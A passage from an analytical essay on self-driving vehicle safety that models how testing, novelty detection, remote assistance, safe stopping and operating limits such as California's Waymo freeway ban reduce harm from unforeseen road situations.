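The generative driving simulators of 2025 and 2026 could relax part of this limit. They learn from large collections of recordings and produce new video or sensor data, often from a written description. A simulator trained on enough general video could show a car a mattress even if none appeared in the company's driving logs. Developers would have more situations to test, but they would still lack the frequencies they need to estimate a failure rate. How often a simulator produces a mattress depends on its training data and instructions, and people are more likely to film a strange event than an ordinary one.

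Finding failures without knowing their frequency would still be valuable. On the road, a failure that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as long to find. In a simulator, it may be just as easy to find as a common one, if the simulator can depict it. If developers could find and repair 90% of all failure types this way, regardless of rarity, the residual failure rate would fall tenfold. Achieving the same reduction through road testing would take 100 times the miles at β = 0.5 and 100,000 times at β = 0.8, so such a simulator would be more valuable when the tail is heavier. More simulation would not reveal the remaining failures, because the simulator could not depict them.

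Smith, who works at the self-driving truck developer Kodiak, describes a different kind of search in *Quantifying Safety Knowns and Unknowns*. The company's risk assessment combines how often a truck meets a scenario, how likely a collision is in that scenario, and how severe it would be. These correspond to p, f and s in the risk formula given at the start. A second tool, BreakPoint, adds realistic errors to the signals inside the driving software during simulation and adjusts them to try to cause a collision.

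BreakPoint may be able to cover some unknown situations without recreating them. Many strange objects could make the software misjudge a speed, and injecting the wrong speed tests how the truck responds to that error, whichever object causes it. The method seems less suited to failures of interpretation, such as when a car detects a worker's sign accurately but doesn't treat it as an instruction to wait.

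Smith says BreakPoint has already found failures that Kodiak's trucks had not met on the road. In his example, the driving software could misjudge the speed of a stalled vehicle. BreakPoint found this failure in minutes, and Kodiak estimates that it would occur once in tens of thousands of miles of driving. This is a company's claim about its own product, with no outside confirmation. A stalled vehicle is also a familiar situation, and at the estimated rate, a fleet driving two million miles a week would meet the failure dozens of times a week. If the claim is accurate, the example shows that simulation can save time, but it is little evidence that simulation can find the rarest failures.

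Public records mostly show the faults that simulation missed, so they aren't enough to determine how well simulators predict new failures. If a developer finds a fault in simulation before release and repairs it, no recall follows. Waymo's recalls therefore don't show what share of its faults simulation caught.

A fairer test would require a company to file a dated list of predicted failures with a regulator before each release. After a year, the regulator would check how many of the new types of failure seen on the road were on the list. If the simulator had predicted 10 out of 20, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%, so the test would need data from several releases or companies. The regulator should also count the predictions that never came true, since a long enough list would include almost any failure.

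## Recognising and surviving what testing missed

However much a developer tests a car, it will meet some situations for the first time in service. People also meet such situations and usually manage. Koopman was once driving when he saw a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle of it. Something seemed odd, so he slowed down, and then he noticed that the dog was standing on its hind legs. It was straining against a leash he couldn't see, and if he had driven on, he would have caught the leash and dragged the dog. He avoided the accident by slowing down before he understood what was wrong. A driverless car can do something similar if it detects that a scene is unfamiliar, reduces the risk and gets help.

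### Detected and undetected surprises

The expected harm per mile from new situations is

ν × [d × a + (1 − d) × b]

Here ν is the number of new situations per mile, and d is the chance that the car detects that a situation is unfamiliar. The chance of harm is a if the car detects this and b if it doesn't. More testing mainly lowers ν, better detection raises d, and safer stopping or better help lowers a. Driving more slowly lowers b, because it makes mistakes less likely to cause harm.

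After the 200 million miles in the invented log from earlier, the fleet meets a new type of situation every 167,000 miles, or about 600 times in 100 million miles. Suppose the cars detect 80% of these situations, and the chance of a serious crash is 0.1% when they do and 5% when they don't. The 480 detected situations then cause about 0.5 crashes and the 120 undetected ones cause six, for a total of 6.5.

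Raising detection to 90% would cut the total by 45%, to 3.5. The table shows how far the fleet would have to drive to achieve the same reduction by making new situations rarer.

| β | Total miles needed | Multiple of current total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 430 million | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 670 million | 3.4 |
| 0.8 | 4.1 billion | 21 |

Better detection is therefore more valuable when the tail is heavier, and less valuable once the car detects nearly everything. At 99% detection, halving the misses would reduce crashes by only 16%, whereas doubling the total mileage would reduce them by 29% at β = 0.5. Halving the risk after detection would reduce them by 33%, so at that point the developer should work on stopping and remote help.

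The formula leaves out false alarms, which can also cause harm. Suppose the car stops unnecessarily once per 1,000 miles and each stop has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a serious crash. That adds one crash per 100 million miles. If the developer reached 90% detection by making the detector so sensitive that false stops became four times as common, the extra stops would add three more crashes over the same distance and cancel the gain from better detection.

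### How often cars ask for help

Operators log requests for remote assistance, which are direct evidence of how often a car's software is uncertain. The most detailed public figures come from Cruise, a robotaxi company that released them in November 2023, just after suspending its service. According to Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*, sessions took up 2% to 4% of driving time, and one assistant typically served 15 to 20 cars. If the cars averaged 12 mph and needed help every 4.5 miles, a typical session lasted about 27 to 54 seconds.

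Those sessions were about 1,800 times as frequent per mile as Cruise's disengagements in 2017–2019. The two figures come from different years, and a disengagement required a failure or a safety concern, while a car could start a session as a precaution. Teslarati's *Cruise CEO explains robotaxi fleet's human remote assistance system* quotes the company's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, as saying that the cars resolved many sessions themselves before a person looked and that many others were quick requests for permission to proceed. He gave no percentage for either group, so the number of routine confirmations is unknown.

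Even less is public about current fleets. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles used remote assistance. All seven refused to give a rate, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, replied only that the frequency "varies".

Waymo's reply does allow a rough upper limit on how much help its cars use. The company had about 70 assistants on duty at any time and a fleet driving more than 4 million miles a week, which comes to at most 10.6 seconds of staff time per mile. Cruise's sessions took 6 to 12 seconds per mile at the assumed 12 mph. Waymo's cars probably use much less than the maximum, because its assistants must be idle some of the time to answer quickly. Still, the staffing figures alone don't show that Waymo's cars need less help than Cruise's did.

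Waymo says its cars' requests for assistance per mile have fallen, and that the cars resolve the "vast majority" before an assistant answers. It also says a car may request help even when it could confidently proceed. Some tasks are as simple as checking whether the car is clean. A raw count of requests would therefore greatly exaggerate how often Waymo's cars meet something new.

Motional, another robotaxi developer, reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026, after it improved how its cars change lanes and avoid obstacles. If interactions for all other reasons stayed equally frequent per mile, the total per mile fell by 89%. If the total didn't fall, interactions for other reasons became more than nine times as frequent. Either way, a few general improvements seem to have helped the cars handle many different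 obstacles, which is the kind of broad repair that a heavy tail requires.

Differing definitions also make companies' figures hard to check. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites an anonymous former Waymo operator who said in 2021 that he had to intervene about 30 times a day. Waymo had reported 21 disengagements for all of 2020. The senator's office says the reason for the gap is unclear, but California's narrow definition of a reportable disengagement may explain much of it.

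A company could learn much more from its cars' requests for help by removing routine checks and sorting the rest by cause. The share of causes that appeared only once would help to estimate how many situations the cars have yet to meet. But the log would cover only the problems that cars detect, because a car sends no request when it is confident but wrong.

### What remote help needs in order to work

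Koopman argues that remote help is safe only if the car can detect when it needs help, the assistant understands the scene and has enough time and control to resolve it, and mistakes are rare. In the formula, the first condition determines d, and the others affect a.

Getting a learned system to request help at the right time is hard because such systems tend to be overconfident in situations they were not trained for. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that was following an articulated bus. Its software detected both halves of the bus but tracked only the front one, and the car drove into the back half. An assistant could not have helped, because the software had discarded the information that should have lowered its confidence.

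An assistant who joins late may lack information that a driver would have had. Koopman's examples include a "road closed" sign the car passed a quarter of a mile earlier and a person on the ground who may have tripped or been hit. In January 2026, a safety monitor in a Tesla robotaxi asked for help with navigation. Electrek (2026) reports that a remote operator took over and drove into a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph. The operator may not have understood the layout of the roadworks, but the cause is not public.

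Delays matter most when many cars request help at once, as happened during the San Francisco power cut, but they also limit what an assistant can do for a single moving car. The Senate report found average one-way transmission delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds and treats the longer ones as a serious risk. A car travelling at 25 mph covers 2.8 metres in 250 milliseconds, the delay Waymo gives for its assistants in the Philippines. It covers more than 220 metres in the 20 seconds an assistant might need to understand a complicated scene. The car therefore has to slow down or stop before requesting help with anything urgent, wherever the assistant is. Waymo says remote assistance is not meant for avoiding collisions.

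Companies also differ in how much control they give their staff:

| Company | What a remote assistant can do |
|---|---|
| Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Zoox | Advise the vehicle or suggest a path, but not drive |
| Waymo | Advise; in rare cases, prompt a stopped car to leave a fast road at 2 mph |
| Tesla | Advise; as a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph |

Waymo said in February 2026 that it had never used its 2 mph tool outside training. Giving remote operators more control can clear a blocked lane sooner, but it also exposes the car to human driving errors. Electrek counts three crashes in which a remote operator was driving a Tesla robotaxi, including one in July 2025 when the car climbed a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. Tesla doesn't disclose how often operators take over, so nobody outside the company can calculate their error rate.

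A mistake in Austin in January 2026 illustrates the last condition. An assistant wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals. The NTSB reports that another vehicle passed the bus just before the assistant replied, which might have made the wrong answer seem more plausible. Transmission delay is an unlikely explanation, because the bus's stop arms were still extended when the Waymo car drove past.

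The incident also reveals a limit to a safeguard that every company describes, in which the vehicle rejects dangerous advice. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed following a suggested path because it had itself detected a cyclist about to cross. In Austin, the car asked because it could not settle the question alone, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

For high-risk questions, a company could require two assistants to agree before the car moves. If each was wrong 1% of the time and their errors were independent, both would be wrong once in 10,000 questions. The real benefit would be smaller, because a poor camera view could mislead both.

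Koopman says that every robotaxi incident in the news is, in a very real sense, a failure of one of his four conditions, but this is too broad to be useful for diagnosis. For example, Waymo blamed its autumn 2025 school-bus violations on a software change. Calling them a failure to ask for help would hide the fault that engineers had to fix.

Koopman and the companies also disagree about how much safety depends on this help. He considers assistants essential for handling edge cases. Aurora says that its trucks should remain safe if nobody answers, because they would make a manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. An operator could test these claims by replaying a random sample of past requests in simulation without the human answers. If nearly all the vehicles stopped safely, assistants would mainly be keeping the service moving, but if some drove on and made a dangerous mistake, assistants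 would be preventing harm.

### How well software detects the unfamiliar

A novelty detector scores each scene by how much it differs from the training data and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar scenes but causes more false alarms.

Koopman's example of a car trained on dry roads and wet roads shows why some new conditions are harder to detect than others. Ice or a flood is very different from both, so a detector has a good chance of flagging it. A damp road lies between them, and the software might treat it as fully dry or fully wet. The road worker with the stop sign is even harder to detect, because the scene contains no strange objects for a detector to flag.

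Two of the studies described earlier give a rough idea of error rates on driving data, although neither tested a detector for live use. The software that found candidate scenes for the CODA collection missed 55% of large unfamiliar objects, and reviewers accepted only about one in 95 of the street scenes it kept. The rejected scenes may not all have been false alarms, because some may have contained unfamiliar objects that were not in the car's way.

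The study of disengagements in Beijing and Guangzhou measured false alarms more directly but gave no miss rate. At best, its test for unfamiliar movement wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary frames. At one check per second, even that would mean a false alarm about every five and a half minutes on average, though they would probably come in bunches.

Other common measures are hard to relate to driving. Many benchmarks for unfamiliar objects set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of the anomalous pixels, then report the share of ordinary pixels it wrongly flags. In an image of two million ordinary pixels, a false-alarm rate of 1% means 20,000 wrongly flagged pixels. These could form one large patch that makes the car brake or thousands of specks that it ignores, so the rate doesn't show how often the car would brake unnecessarily.

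A detector can also do well on anomalies that its testers chose and badly on those that nobody thought of. Testers tend to choose things that look strange, such as an animal or a sofa on the road. Suppose a detector catches 95% of strange objects but only 30% of unusual combinations of ordinary things. A test of only strange objects would give a detection rate of 95%. If four-fifths of the new situations on real roads were unusual combinations and the rest were strange objects, the true rate would be 43%.

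Adjusting the detector after each test can make this worse. If developers train the detector or choose its threshold using the same kinds of anomaly they later test on, the result shows how well it recognises those kinds.

A fairer estimate needs new situations that someone found without using the detector. Reviewers could watch a random sample of drives, mark everything that was new to the system, and check whether the detector had flagged it. If it had flagged 30 of 50 such situations, d would be about 60%, with a 95% range of roughly 45% to 74%. Finding 50 could take a lot of viewing, so reviewers might have to concentrate on drives with hard braking, complaints or police citations, which would overrepresent situations the car handled badly. None of the seven companies gave a miss rate in its letter.

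### When stopping is not safe

After a car detects something unfamiliar, its usual fallback is to stop or pull over, which engineers call reaching a minimal risk condition. Motional says its cars do this if they lose the connection during a support session, and that it may send staff to the scene if remote advice doesn't solve the problem.

Stopping lowers the risk of a high-speed crash, but it can transfer risk to other people. In the San Francisco cases that Koopman and Widen describe, robotaxis often got in the way of emergency crews by stopping, not by driving dangerously. Nobody definitively showed that these incidents had harmed anyone, but they could delay and distract crews. Eleven of the 74 cases the fire department reported happened near the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district with many emergency calls. The same stop can therefore do much more harm on one street than on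 another.

Frequent stops also add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and blocks a lane for ten minutes once every 20,000 miles. It would cause 200 blockages a week, totalling about 33 hours. If 1% of them delayed an ambulance or fire engine, there would be two such delays a week. A crash rate would not include those delays, though California's new immobilisation reports should record some of the stops.

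Pulling over can be more dangerous than staying still. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that struck a pedestrian after another vehicle had thrown the person into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then moved towards the side of the road, dragging the person underneath. Clearing the lane would be sensible after many minor collisions, but here it added to the harm because the robotaxi had lost track of the pedestrian.

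The Senate report also criticises the companies for assuming that a vehicle can reach a safe place without human guidance. The assumption is weakest in unfamiliar surroundings, where the car may also misjudge the hard shoulder or the traffic behind it. Developers should therefore test the fallback in the situations most likely to trigger it, because tests on clear roads would understate the risk.

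A shared cause can also stop many cars at once. One mass stranding was blamed on a concert overloading the mobile network, even though the cars were on a different street. Zoox says it monitors how busy its assistants are and reduces the number of available robotaxis if necessary. This might keep a surge of requests from growing, but it can't free cars that have already lost their connection. Waymo says its cars can keep driving without a connection until they find a suitable place to pull over, which should leave fewer of them in traffic lanes.

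### Narrower operating limits

Restricting where and when a car drives can reduce the expected harm from hazards that nobody has identified. The clearest example is keeping it off fast roads, because a car at 65 mph has nearly seven times the kinetic energy it has at 25 mph and less time to react to whatever appears.

California's freeway ban on Waymo, which took effect on 11 November 2026, is a limit of this kind. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that the ban covers both driverless rides and driverless testing. Waymo describes its own freeway pause in other markets as temporary (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

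The limit makes the service less useful. Waymo had offered freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Some trips there will now take longer, and the extra driving on city streets brings risks, including more encounters with pedestrians and cyclists. But most of the service continues, since Waymo says it still provides more than half a million trips a week on surface streets.

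This limit is easy to enforce because a map shows where the freeways are. Limits based on weather or road conditions are harder to enforce because the car or its operator must detect the condition in time. Koopman and Widen add that a car needs a safe response when an unforeseen event suddenly puts it outside its limits. For example, a rule against driving on flooded roads doesn't help a car that is already on a road when it floods.

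A restriction also reduces risk only while it lasts. Waymo stopped freeway rides in May but resumed them in late July, less than four months before the ban. The DMV now wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

For construction zones, the zero-failure rule gives a rough estimate of the evidence needed. If a fixed software version met 300 independent closures without entering any, Waymo could be 95% confident that it fails at fewer than 1% of them. A fleet that met 100 closures a week could still enter one every week at that rate, so the DMV might reasonably demand a much longer record. The category "other road situations" has no equivalent test because nobody can list everything in it. For those situations, the evidence would have to show how reliably the cars notice that something is wrong and what happens next.
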